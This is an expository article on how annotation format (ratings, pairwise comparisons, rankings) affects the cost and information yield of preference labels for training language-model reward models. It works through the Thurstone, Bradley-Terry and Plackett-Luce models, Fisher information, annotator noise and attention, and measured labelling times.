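# Annotation cost and information yield of ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings

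## Ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings as preference labels

A preference label records how good a person found some output, or which of several outputs the person liked best. Developers of large language models collect these labels to train reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how good people would find the response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers often build a reward model by replacing the final layer of an existing language model with a new layer that outputs one number.

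The reward model then stands in for people during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that score well. There are too many responses for people to score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million generated texts for each task. They got good results on the writing-style tasks with only 5,000 human answers, from which the reward model had to generalise to the other texts.

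Some tasks need no human opinion, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats training on such tasks as a separate stage of modern practice and reserves preference data for matters of style and taste that are hard to quantify. Tone, politeness and harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate, and Liu and colleagues add that people often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write an ideal one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes collecting preference data at large scale as expensive and time-consuming, so it matters how a developer puts the question to annotators, the people who label the data.

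### One prompt, four ways to ask

PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models, contains the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" Liu and colleagues reproduce two answers to it. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", who had left office. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Two invented answers bring the set to four:

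- A: Cyril Ramaphosa, with the advice to check a recent source (GPT-4)
- B: "Cyril Ramaphosa." (invented)
- C: "Yes, I do." (invented)
- D: "Jacob Zuma." (the other model in PRISM)

An annotator who likes the advice in A and thinks a wrong name worse than a useless reply might label the set as follows.

| Format | What the annotator does | Answer | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores each response from 1 to 7 | A 6, B 6, C 2, D 1 | 4 |
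| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of A and D | A | 1 |
| Best-of-four choice | Picks the best of all four | A | 1 |
| Four-way ranking | Orders all four from best to worst | A, B, C, D | 1 |

A judgment is one answer by one annotator to one question. The four ratings are therefore four judgments, which could come from four different people, while the ranking is a single judgment, however long it takes.

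Each format records different information. The ratings tie A and B but show a wide gap between B and C. The ranking separates A from B but doesn't show the size of the gap between B and C, since the annotator would give the same order if C were nearly as good as B. The best-of-four choice doesn't order B, C and D, and the pairwise comparison doesn't include B or C.

Developers have used all of these formats, sometimes more than one at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 7 and then rank the whole set. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), others showed annotators two responses and asked for the better one. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators to pick the best of four responses. They had tried absolute scores in early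 experiments but dropped them because people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it explains their choice but is only weak evidence about absolute scores in general.

### From answers to qualities

Even careful annotators disagree. When researchers on Ziegler and colleagues' team answered their own best-of-four questions, any two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A label is therefore a noisy measurement of quality. Inferring quality from labels requires a model of how likely each label is, given the quality of the items being judged.

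The first such model dates from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model for chess a year later. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to apply this kind of model to human choices between texts from large pretrained language models. They took the method from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in simulated environments.

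Thurstone assumed that the quality a person perceives in an item fluctuates from one look to the next. The perceived values form a normal distribution around a typical value $S$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The person prefers item 1 whenever its perceived value at that moment is the higher of the two. His law relates the distance between two items to the share of judgments that favour the first:

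$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is that share converted into standard deviations on the normal curve, and $r$ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgment. In the simplest case, which Thurstone numbered V, the fluctuations are uncorrelated and equally large, and their standard deviation is the unit of the scale. The law then shrinks to $S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$. Turned round, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, it gives the probability of a comparison:

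$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

If 76% of judgments favour item 1, then $x_{12}$ is about 0.71 and the items lie one unit apart. Thurstone considered Case V suitable only for rather coarse scaling. He also gave reasons why $r$ might not be zero. A generous mood improves a judge's impression of both items, while contrast makes one item look worse beside a good one. Both effects seem just as possible for an annotator who sees several chatbot answers on the screen.

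The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give it in two equivalent forms, one with a positive strength $\pi_i$ for each item and one with its logarithm $\lambda_i = \log \pi_i$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)}}$$

They note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice. The units differ, so a 76% preference is a distance of 1 on Thurstone's scale but about 1.15 on the $\lambda$ scale.

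In a reward model, $\lambda_i$ is the score $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. If an annotator preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

which is small when the reward model already gave the recorded choice a high probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add 10 to both and nothing changes, so comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point, and developers have to choose one by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to mean 0 and variance 1. It also means that a pile of comparisons between bad responses can show which was the least bad without ever showing that all of them were bad. A rating at least attempts to record that.

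For rankings the usual choice is the Plackett-Luce model. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*, describe a ranking as a sequence of choices: the annotator picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For $K$ responses in the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K$:

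$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \cdots \succ i_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_{i_j}}}{\sum_{m=j}^{K} e^{\lambda_{i_m}}}$$

The first factor alone is the probability of a best-of-$K$ choice, which Ziegler and colleagues trained on. With two responses, the product has one factor and becomes the Bradley-Terry model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same formula with prompts and responses in place of generic items.

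The Plackett-Luce model assumes Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Thurstone's contrast effect would violate this axiom. If seeing D made annotators value the caution in A more, the odds of choosing A over B would change when D was shown.

All three models assume that each response has a true quality, that the annotator perceives this quality plus random noise, and that the annotator's answer follows the perceived values. Normally distributed noise produces Thurstone's model. Noise from the double-exponential distribution produces the other two, as *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) describes for choices from two or more items.

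### A worked example

Take three responses with qualities $\lambda_A = 2$, $\lambda_B = 1$ and $\lambda_C = 0$. Their strengths $e^{\lambda}$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who compares A with B picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} = 0.73$$

The same calculation gives 0.73 for B over C, because the gap is the same size, and 0.88 for A over C.

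For the full ranking A, B, C the annotator must first pick A from all three and then B from the remaining two:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72 + 1} \times \frac{2.72}{2.72 + 1} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.49$$

So the correct order is the most likely of the six, but it comes up slightly less than half the time. The next most likely is B, A, C, with a probability of 0.22. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 0.02.

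### Judgments and stored pairs

Software for training reward models commonly takes pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Developers who have collected rankings therefore often split them into pairs, which is called rank breaking. The ranking A, B, C, D from the South African example becomes six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In the data file, these pairs look the same as pairs from six separate comparisons.

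If an annotator answers the three comparisons in the worked example separately, with fresh noise each time, the answers have a 0.13 probability of forming a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three pairs taken from one ranking can never form a cycle, because A over B and B over C imply A over C. With four responses, six separate comparisons have 64 possible sets of answers, of which only 24 are consistent with a ranking.

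Errors in pairs taken from the same ranking are also correlated. In six separate comparisons, each response appears three times, and the annotator rereads it each time. In a ranking, the annotator forms one impression of each response, and that impression affects three of the six pairs. If the annotator misses that D names a former president and ranks it first, that one mistake produces three wrong rows. Ouyang and colleagues, who stored rankings of four to nine responses as pairs, found that the pairs from one task were "very correlated".

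The number of rows is thus a poor guide to how much information a dataset contains. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, so a dataset of 36,000 pairs might come from 36,000 separate comparisons or from only 1,000 rankings.

Counting judgments instead would err in the other direction, because a four-way ranking counts as one judgment but surely carries more information than one comparison. It also takes longer to make, though how much longer is hard to guess from the number of responses. Ziegler and colleagues chose four options partly because the annotator then reads the prompt once for all of them. If the prompt is a long article and the responses are one-line summaries, two more responses add little time. If the prompt is a short question and the responses are a page long, each extra response adds almost its full reading time, plus the time needed to rank it against the others.

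### Information divided by time

A fair comparison of formats needs a ratio:

$$\text{information yield per hour} = \frac{\text{information per judgment}}{\text{hours per judgment}}$$

One convenient unit for the numerator is the equivalent comparison. A judgment counts as $n$ equivalent comparisons if it estimates the qualities of the responses with the same total precision, measured by Fisher information, as $n$ independent pairwise comparisons would.

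Whether ranking yields more information per hour than pairwise comparison depends on how many comparisons each ranking is worth and how long it takes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a comparison takes one minute and a ranking of four responses takes five. In an hour, an annotator makes 60 comparisons or 12 rankings. Each ranking produces six pairs, so the 12 rankings fill 72 rows of the data file, 20% more than the comparisons. But if each ranking is only as informative as four comparisons, an hour of ranking is worth 48 comparisons, 20% fewer than 60. If annotators can rank four responses in three minutes instead of five, the hour is worth 80 comparisons, and ranking again yields more.

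The time a label takes and the information it provides both depend on more than its format. The time depends on the length of the texts, the interface and how tired the annotator is, so a developer has to measure it by timing annotators on the actual task. The information depends on how noisy the annotators' answers are and how much the responses differ in quality, which a developer can only estimate from the answers.

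## How much information one rating or one comparison carries

The number of possible answers limits how much information a judgment can carry. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry at most 1 bit. A rating on a scale with $L$ points can carry at most $\log_2 L$ bits, which is 2.3 for five points, 2.8 for seven and 6.6 for a hundred. By these limits, one seven-point rating can carry as much information as nearly three comparisons.

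An annotator's answer carries much less information than the number of possible answers would allow. For example, ratings picked at random on a 100-point scale vary a great deal but carry no information about the responses. Mutual information measures what a developer gains from an answer, as the average number of bits by which the answer reduces uncertainty about some quantity of interest. The gain depends on which quantity is of interest. A comparison can carry a good deal of information about which response is better and almost none about how much better it is.

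### What noise leaves of one bit

Suppose a developer has no idea which of two responses is better. That is 1 bit of uncertainty. An annotator who is right with probability $p$ then picks response A. The developer should now believe, with probability $p$, that A is better, and the uncertainty that remains is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

so the comparison has carried $1 - H(p)$ bits. An annotator who is right 99% of the time supplies 0.92 bits per comparison. At 90% the figure is 0.53, at 75% it is 0.19, and at 60% only 0.03. An annotator halfway between guessing and perfection therefore supplies less than a fifth of a bit.

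Developers seldom know $p$, because preference tasks have no answer key, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and err independently, their agreement rate $a$ determines $p$:

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, $p$ is about 0.84 and each comparison carries about 0.36 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

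Real agreement rates can be lower. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk choose the more relevant of two images for a search query, and the better of two advertising taglines. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on the images and 56% on the taglines. By the formula above, that gives 0.29 bits per comparison for the images and 0.09 for the taglines. Neither task involved chatbot responses, but judging a tagline's originality and clarity is fairly similar to judging a paragraph's style.

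These conversions rest on strong assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the assumption that annotators are equally accurate on every pair. Agreement would also be 73% if 46% of the pairs were so obvious that everyone got them right and people guessed on the rest. The average comparison would then carry 0.46 bits if the developer could tell which pairs were obvious. If not, a single label would be right with probability 0.73 and carry only 0.16 bits. Shared mistakes also make annotators look more accurate than they are, because two annotators who both favour the longer response will agree often, even when they are wrong. The formula also assumes that one response really is better, but two people with different tastes might both be right.

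A second person's label adds less information than the first. With $p$ at 0.84, two independent labels on the same pair carry 0.57 bits together, of which the second adds only 0.21. No number of labels can carry more than 1 bit about which item in the pair is better, because the question has only two possible answers.

### How many bits a rating carries

In the early 1950s psychologists began to measure how much information people transmit when they judge single items without a comparison. Participants identified stimuli presented one at a time from a known set, and the experimenters computed the mutual information between stimulus and answer. When Irwin Pollack tested pitch this way, listeners never confused tones in sets of two or three, rarely did with four, and made many mistakes with fourteen. The information transmitted rose with the size of the set to about 2 bits and then levelled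 off at 2.5, equivalent to identifying about six pitches without error. Extending the range of frequencies by a factor of 20 barely changed the result.

Wendell Garner found a limit of 2.3 bits for judgments of loudness, using sets of 4 to 20 intensities. The limit was 1.9 bits for the saltiness of water and 3.25 bits for the position of a pointer on a line. In the pointer experiment, participants who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 transmitted about as much information as those who chose from only the positions in use. Capacity averaged 2.6 bits, or six to seven distinguishable levels, across all the one-dimensional judgments that psychologists had measured by 1956.

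A seven-point scale, which can carry at most 2.8 bits, is therefore about as fine as most people could use. On a 100-point scale, about 4 of the 6.6 bits would carry no information. Survey research roughly supports this. Since the 1950s, when Bendig and Hughes tried scales of different lengths, the usual advice has been to use between three and nine points. Scales with two to four points tend to have poor reliability and discrimination, both of which improve up to about seven points. With more than ten points, people repeat their own answers less consistently. The findings vary, and some researchers have argued for as few as three points.

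Several ratings of the same item carry more information than one rating, but less than the sum of what each would carry alone. Listeners who judged both the pitch and the loudness of a sound transmitted 3.1 bits, while the capacities measured separately add up to 4.8 bits. Listeners who rated six properties of a sound transmitted 7.2 bits in total, or 1.2 bits per rating. A developer who asks for separate scores on accuracy, tone and length will probably see a similar reduction.

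The tone experiments flatter ratings in one respect. The stimuli covered a wide range and participants perceived them with little noise, while chatbot responses to one prompt may be close in quality and hard to judge. If qualities follow a normal distribution with variance $v$, and a rating adds normal noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$, the rating carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{\sigma_c^2}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

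For a rating to carry 2.6 bits, the noise would have to be about one-sixth as large as the spread of qualities. If noise and spread are equal, a rating carries 0.5 bits. Under the same conditions, an annotator who forms two equally noisy impressions and reports only which is higher supplies 0.28 bits about the difference between the two items. The rating still carries more information, but less than twice as much, whereas the ceilings differ by a factor of nearly three.

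Differences between annotators further reduce the information a rating carries. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, mention annotators who habitually score high or low, and biases that shift over time. If a generous annotator gives one response a 6 and a severe one gives another a 5, the developer can't tell whether the responses differ or only the annotators do. A person who never goes below 4 on a seven-point scale uses only four points, so each rating carries at most 2 bits. Developers can correct a constant bias by subtracting each annotator's average, provided that each person rates plenty of comparable items. Drift is harder to correct because the right adjustment may change within a day. In a comparison, an annotator's general severity applies to both items and cancels out.

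Errors in ratings may also not average out across many annotators. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions in two datasets of human feedback, one of them PRISM. Removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Collecting more ratings from the same people would have made the average more precise without correcting this bias.

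In *How many bits per rating?*, a study of recommender systems, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how much preference information ratings on different scales carry. Earlier research had found that coarse scales, such as thumbs up or down, take less time, but Kluver and colleagues found that these scales yielded less useful predictions. To settle this trade-off, they proposed measuring "preference bits per second", the same kind of ratio as information yield per hour.

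### Fisher information

Bits about which item is better run out at 1, and a reward model needs more than the order anyway. It has to place responses on a scale, so the developer also wants to know how precisely a judgment measures the gap $\delta$ between two qualities. Fisher information measures this:

$$I(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}\log P(\text{answer} \mid \delta)\right)^{2}\right]$$

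A judgment has high Fisher information if a small change in the gap would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers. Fisher information adds up over independent judgments, and with many of them, the variance of a good estimate of the gap is about one divided by the total information.

Imagine an annotator who perceives the gap with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports the perceived value as a number. Such a direct reading has Fisher information $1/\sigma^2$, whatever the gap. In a pairwise comparison under Thurstone's model, the annotator perceives the same noisy value but reports only whether it is above or below zero. The probability of choosing the first item is $P = \Phi(\delta/\sigma)$. (In Case V, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{2}$.)

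For an answer with two options, the definition simplifies to the squared slope of $P$ divided by $P(1-P)$. At a tie, $P$ is one half and its slope is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so

$$I(0) = \frac{1/(2\pi\sigma^2)}{1/4} = \frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2} \approx \frac{0.64}{\sigma^2}$$

A comparison between nearly equal items thus keeps $2/\pi$, about 64%, of the information in a direct reading, even though the annotator reports only the sign of the difference. It takes about 157 comparisons to match 100 readings.

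The loss grows with the gap between the items. When the gap equals $\sigma$, so that 84% of annotators prefer the better item, a comparison keeps 44% of the information in a reading. At a gap of $2\sigma$ it keeps only 13%, because almost everyone gives the same answer to such a pair and would still do so if the gap were somewhat larger or smaller.

### When comparisons beat ratings

No annotator reads off gaps directly, so the useful contest is between comparisons and ratings of single items. Take $d$ items of similar quality and a budget of $n$ judgments, spread evenly. With ratings, each item receives $n/d$ of them, and averaging leaves a squared error of

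$$\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

With comparisons, each item takes part in $2n/d$ of them, since every comparison involves two items. Each contributes Fisher information of $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$. If there are many items, errors in the estimated qualities of an item's opponents largely average out, and the squared error is about

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Comparisons are therefore more precise when $\sigma^2 < (4/\pi)\,\sigma_c^2$, or about $1.27\,\sigma_c^2$.

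This condition allows the noise in a comparison to be slightly larger than the noise in a rating, but a comparison contains the noise of two impressions. If each impression has standard deviation $s$, then $\sigma^2 = 2s^2$ and the condition becomes $s < 0.80\,\sigma_c$. A comparison therefore carries more information than a rating only if people judge each item with at least 20% less noise when comparing than when rating. If their impressions are equally noisy in both formats, a comparison carries 64% as much information as a rating, and less when the items differ widely.

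A direct comparison may carry more information than a pair of ratings. Two ratings can be converted into a comparison by checking which is higher, and the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that this conversion cannot add information. But the theorem applies to direct comparisons only if they match the ones converted from ratings, and people apparently don't compare two things by first giving each a score. Shah and colleagues argued in 2014 that direct comparisons differ from converted ratings, since their workers usually made fewer errors when comparing directly.

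Differences in annotators' severity can close the gap between ratings and comparisons. If different annotators rate each item, nobody corrects for their severity, and their personal averages vary with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the noise variance of a rating rises from $\sigma_c^2$ to $\sigma_c^2 + \tau^2$. Comparisons then become as informative as ratings once $\tau$ reaches about $0.76\,\sigma_c$, even if the underlying impressions are no better. For annotators whose own ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point on a seven-point scale, this requires a standard deviation of about three-quarters of a point between their personal averages. Differences of that size seem plausible.

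The $\pi/4$ in this calculation holds for near-ties and large samples. For a result that covers every set of qualities within a limit, Shah and colleagues used the minimax error, meaning the error that the best possible estimation method leaves in the worst case. They assumed normal noise, a large enough $n$ and an even spread of judgments, and required every item's quality to lie within a distance $B$ of the average. Per item, the minimax squared error $M$ is

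$$M_{\text{ratings}} = \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \;\le\; M_{\text{comparisons}} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)\,[1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma)]$. This factor shrinks as the widest possible gap grows, because comparisons between very unequal items almost always come out the same way and reveal little about the size of the gap.

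In the theorem, the error bounds for ratings and comparisons share the factor $d/n$, so doubling the number of judgments halves the bound in either format, even though a rating can take many values and a comparison only two. If comparisons are the better choice for 100 items, growing the project to 10,000 items doesn't by itself change that. The choice depends on the two noise levels and on how far apart the items can be.

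The theorem is almost useless for locating the break-even point. With $B = \sigma$, the two constants for comparisons are about 0.00002 and 10,000, and the proof is consistent with any value in between, including the $\pi/4$ for near-ties. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues restated the result with unspecified constants and left the exact boundary to future work. Their practical advice from 2014, which doesn't require knowing the boundary, was to collect a small sample in each format, on items where the truth is known, and estimate the noise.

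Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same thing, a problem that remains even with a good estimate of the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B when asked directly but gave B the higher number. Making either format more precise would not remove this kind of disagreement.

### Near-ties and obvious pairs

Ranking the same comparisons by bits and by Fisher information can give opposite orders of usefulness. The table, which uses Thurstone's model, shows how many bits a comparison gives about which item is better when the developer knows the size of the gap but has no idea of its direction. It shows Fisher information as a share of what a direct reading would give.

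| Gap between the items | Chance of picking the better one | Bits about which is better | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 64% |
| $0.5\sigma$ | 69% | 0.11 | 58% |
| $1\sigma$ | 84% | 0.37 | 44% |
| $2\sigma$ | 98% | 0.84 | 13% |
| $3\sigma$ | 99.9% | 0.99 | 1% |

When one item is obviously better, a single comparison is nearly enough to establish the order, but even a hundred comparisons of the same pair give a poor estimate of how far apart the items are. A single comparison gives almost no information about the order of two nearly tied items, but a hundred that split 52 to 48 would show fairly precisely that the gap is small, which is useful for placing both items on a scale.

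The bits in the table also assume that the developer knew nothing about the answer beforehand. Often the developer can already guess it from an existing reward model or a glance at the two texts. If the developer is 95% sure beforehand, a comparison at a gap of $2\sigma$ carries 0.21 bits instead of 0.84. Obvious pairs are therefore less informative than the table indicates, because pairs that are easy for annotators are usually easy to guess in advance.

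*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed 31,854 comparisons from a laboratory task in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known for every trial. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, because the task is symmetric. A wider gap makes the correct answer more likely, but one answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. The size of the gap can be estimated only from the proportions of choices, after many people have judged the same pair or the same items have been compared with many others.

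### Inattentive annotators

Vote proportions can also mislead because they depend on what annotators know. In the earlier question about the South African president, one response names Cyril Ramaphosa and the other names Jacob Zuma. An annotator who knows the answer sees a large difference, but one who doesn't and is in a hurry may choose more or less at random. If most annotators do this, the votes split nearly evenly, and a reward model trained on them learns to score the right and wrong names about equally.

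Xing builds this into the Bradley-Terry model with an attention multiplier $\beta$ and a default $\eta$. The default covers habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as choosing whatever is on the left:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta + \beta\Delta)}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the quality gap that the annotator would find after careful thought. When $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When $\beta = 0$, the gap does not affect the answer. If $\eta$ is also zero, the labels are coin tosses, which vary as much as labels can but carry no information about quality.

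For a known $\beta$ and $\eta$, the Fisher information of one label about $\Delta$ is

$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\,P(1-P) \le \frac{\beta^2}{4}$$

Near a tie, the information in a label scales with the square of the annotator's attention, $\beta$, so an annotator with half the attention must give four labels to supply the same information as one. Mutual information also scales with the square of attention when attention is low. If true gaps have a variance of 1 and there is no default, a label carries about 0.045 bits at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.011 bits at $\beta = 0.25$.

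The square law follows from the model, and Xing did not measure it in annotators. It is the same dependence on noise as in Thurstone's formula, where $1/\sigma$ plays the part of $\beta$. The law matters in practice because the number of labels needed rises quickly as $\beta\Delta$ falls. By Xing's lower bound, deciding which of two responses is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when $\beta\Delta$ is 1, 14 when it is 0.5 and 325 when it is 0.1.

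In the task with the rotated bars, the multiplier ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. Fisher information per near-tie comparison scales with the square of the multiplier, so it varied 36-fold across participants. Some of this variation must reflect eyesight and effort, which the multiplier doesn't separate from attention, and the range may be different for preferences between texts.

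More labels of the same kind can't separate a small gap from a large one that annotators overlooked. The probability of an answer depends on the product $\beta\Delta$ of attention and quality gap, so a gap of 2 seen with a quarter of the attention produces the same vote probabilities as a gap of 0.5 seen with full attention. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair, all the gaps shrink by the same factor and the order is preserved. If $\beta$ varies from pair to pair, the order itself can be wrong. Xing gives an example with three items of quality 2, 1 and 0. In every pair, most annotators choose the better item, but they pay much closer attention when comparing the lower two. The middle item therefore beats the lowest by such a wide margin that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks it above the best item, even with unlimited data.

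The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to zero, and varying attention should make real votes depart from this. Xing tested for such departures in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, the inconsistency was larger than chance would explain ($p = 0.008$), but tiny. Forcing the votes onto a single scale of quality lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that loss was sampling noise. Pooling different prompts and different voters could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. The test would also not detect a lapse that affected all pairs equally, or a general liking for some style that raised a model's score against every opponent.

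If the square law holds for annotators, slower work might yield more information per hour. An annotator who takes twice as long over each comparison, and attends twice as well, supplies up to four times as much information per label near a tie and up to twice as much per hour. If doubling the time raises attention by only a fifth, information per label rises by 44% but information per hour falls by 28%.

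## What a judgment costs in time and money

To compare two chatbot answers, an annotator reads the question, reads both answers and then decides. A simple model of the time adds up these steps:

$$T = t_{\text{prompt}} + K\,t_{\text{response}} + t_{\text{decide}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses on the screen. It is 1 for a rating and 2 for a comparison, because an annotator has to read both responses to choose between them. The annotator reads the prompt once in either case.

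Which term is largest depends on the material. The invented figures below use a reading speed of four words per second and the same deciding time for both formats.

| Material | Prompt | Each response | Deciding | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, seen at a glance | 0 s | 1 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
| 40-word summary of a 600-word article | 150 s | 10 s | 10 s | 170 s | 180 s |
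| 800-word technical answer to a 40-word question | 10 s | 200 s | 20 s | 230 s | 430 s |

Annotators judging images spend most of their time deciding. When they judge summaries, they spend most of it reading the article, so a second summary adds only 6% to the time. With long technical answers, they spend nearly all of it reading the answers, and comparing two takes 87% longer than rating one.

Even if comparisons took no longer than ratings, they would yield more information about items of similar quality only if the impressions behind them were at least 20% less noisy. If a comparison takes $R$ times as long as a rating, the noise in each impression has to fall to $\sqrt{2/(\pi R)}$ of its level in a rating before comparisons yield more information per hour. That requires a reduction of 22% for the summaries and 42% for the technical answers.

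Rating an item and comparing two may take different amounts of time, though. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took 27.3 seconds to rate a painting and 10.7 seconds to compare two. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), with eight participants, found no clear difference in time for captioned images. Each rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption.

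Sharing a prompt saves time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in Japanese translations and scored each one. They spent 77.8 seconds per translated paragraph when they saw one version at a time and 55.4 seconds when they saw two side by side. If the whole saving came from reading the source once instead of twice, reading the source took about 45 seconds and everything else about 33. This probably overstates the reading time, since the translators also marked fewer errors per paragraph when they saw two versions (1.3 against 1.9).

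By the same arithmetic, the time per paragraph should fall to 48 seconds with three versions and 44 with four. The actual times were 53.7 and 59.3 seconds. Some of the work apparently grows faster than the number of responses, so it is safe to assume a fixed deciding time only for small $K$.

### Measured times for language-model outputs

Annotators take about a minute to compare short chatbot replies. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators on 4,200 comparisons of replies to conversations of three to five turns. Excluding idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, annotators took a mean of 56 seconds to judge which reply was more harmless (median 48) and 57 seconds to judge which was more helpful (median 47).

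The conversations came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 items from its helpfulness part, averaging 84 words in the prompt and 272 in the two responses together. At four words per second, reading an average item takes 89 seconds, well over the minute that He and colleagues measured for the whole judgment. The two teams used different items, but the gap suggests that annotators don't read everything.

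De Langis and colleagues tracked how annotators read by blurring the text and having them uncover it with the mouse. Annotators often stopped before the end of a response, and they skipped more words in the response they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). In 54% of trials they returned to some part of the text, most often to the response they ended up choosing. The reading term in the model is therefore only roughly proportional to length. An annotator who gives up on a poor response halfway saves time but may miss something in the second half.

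Judging long answers takes several minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators were given a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each, the task took 455 seconds, only 9% more.

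The annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about forty boxes per pair. They can hardly have done all of this in the 36 extra seconds, so some of the marking probably overlapped with the ordinary judgment. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators already had to read carefully and reason about their preferences to choose between the two texts, so recording their reasons added little time. The 9% is approximate, because there were only four annotators and outlying times were removed, but reading and thinking clearly took far longer than recording the answer.

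The extra 36 seconds improved training. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each disliked passage and treated every rewrite as better than the version before it. This gave 10.4 training pairs per item instead of one, although people had directly compared only one of those pairs. Human judges preferred a model trained on the rewrites to one trained on the plain choices, even when both models were trained on the same number of pairs.

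Explaining a judgment afterwards takes much longer than making it. When He and colleagues had annotators watch a replay of their own session and explain each decision aloud, the explanation took another 275 to 309 seconds, about five times as long as the judgment.

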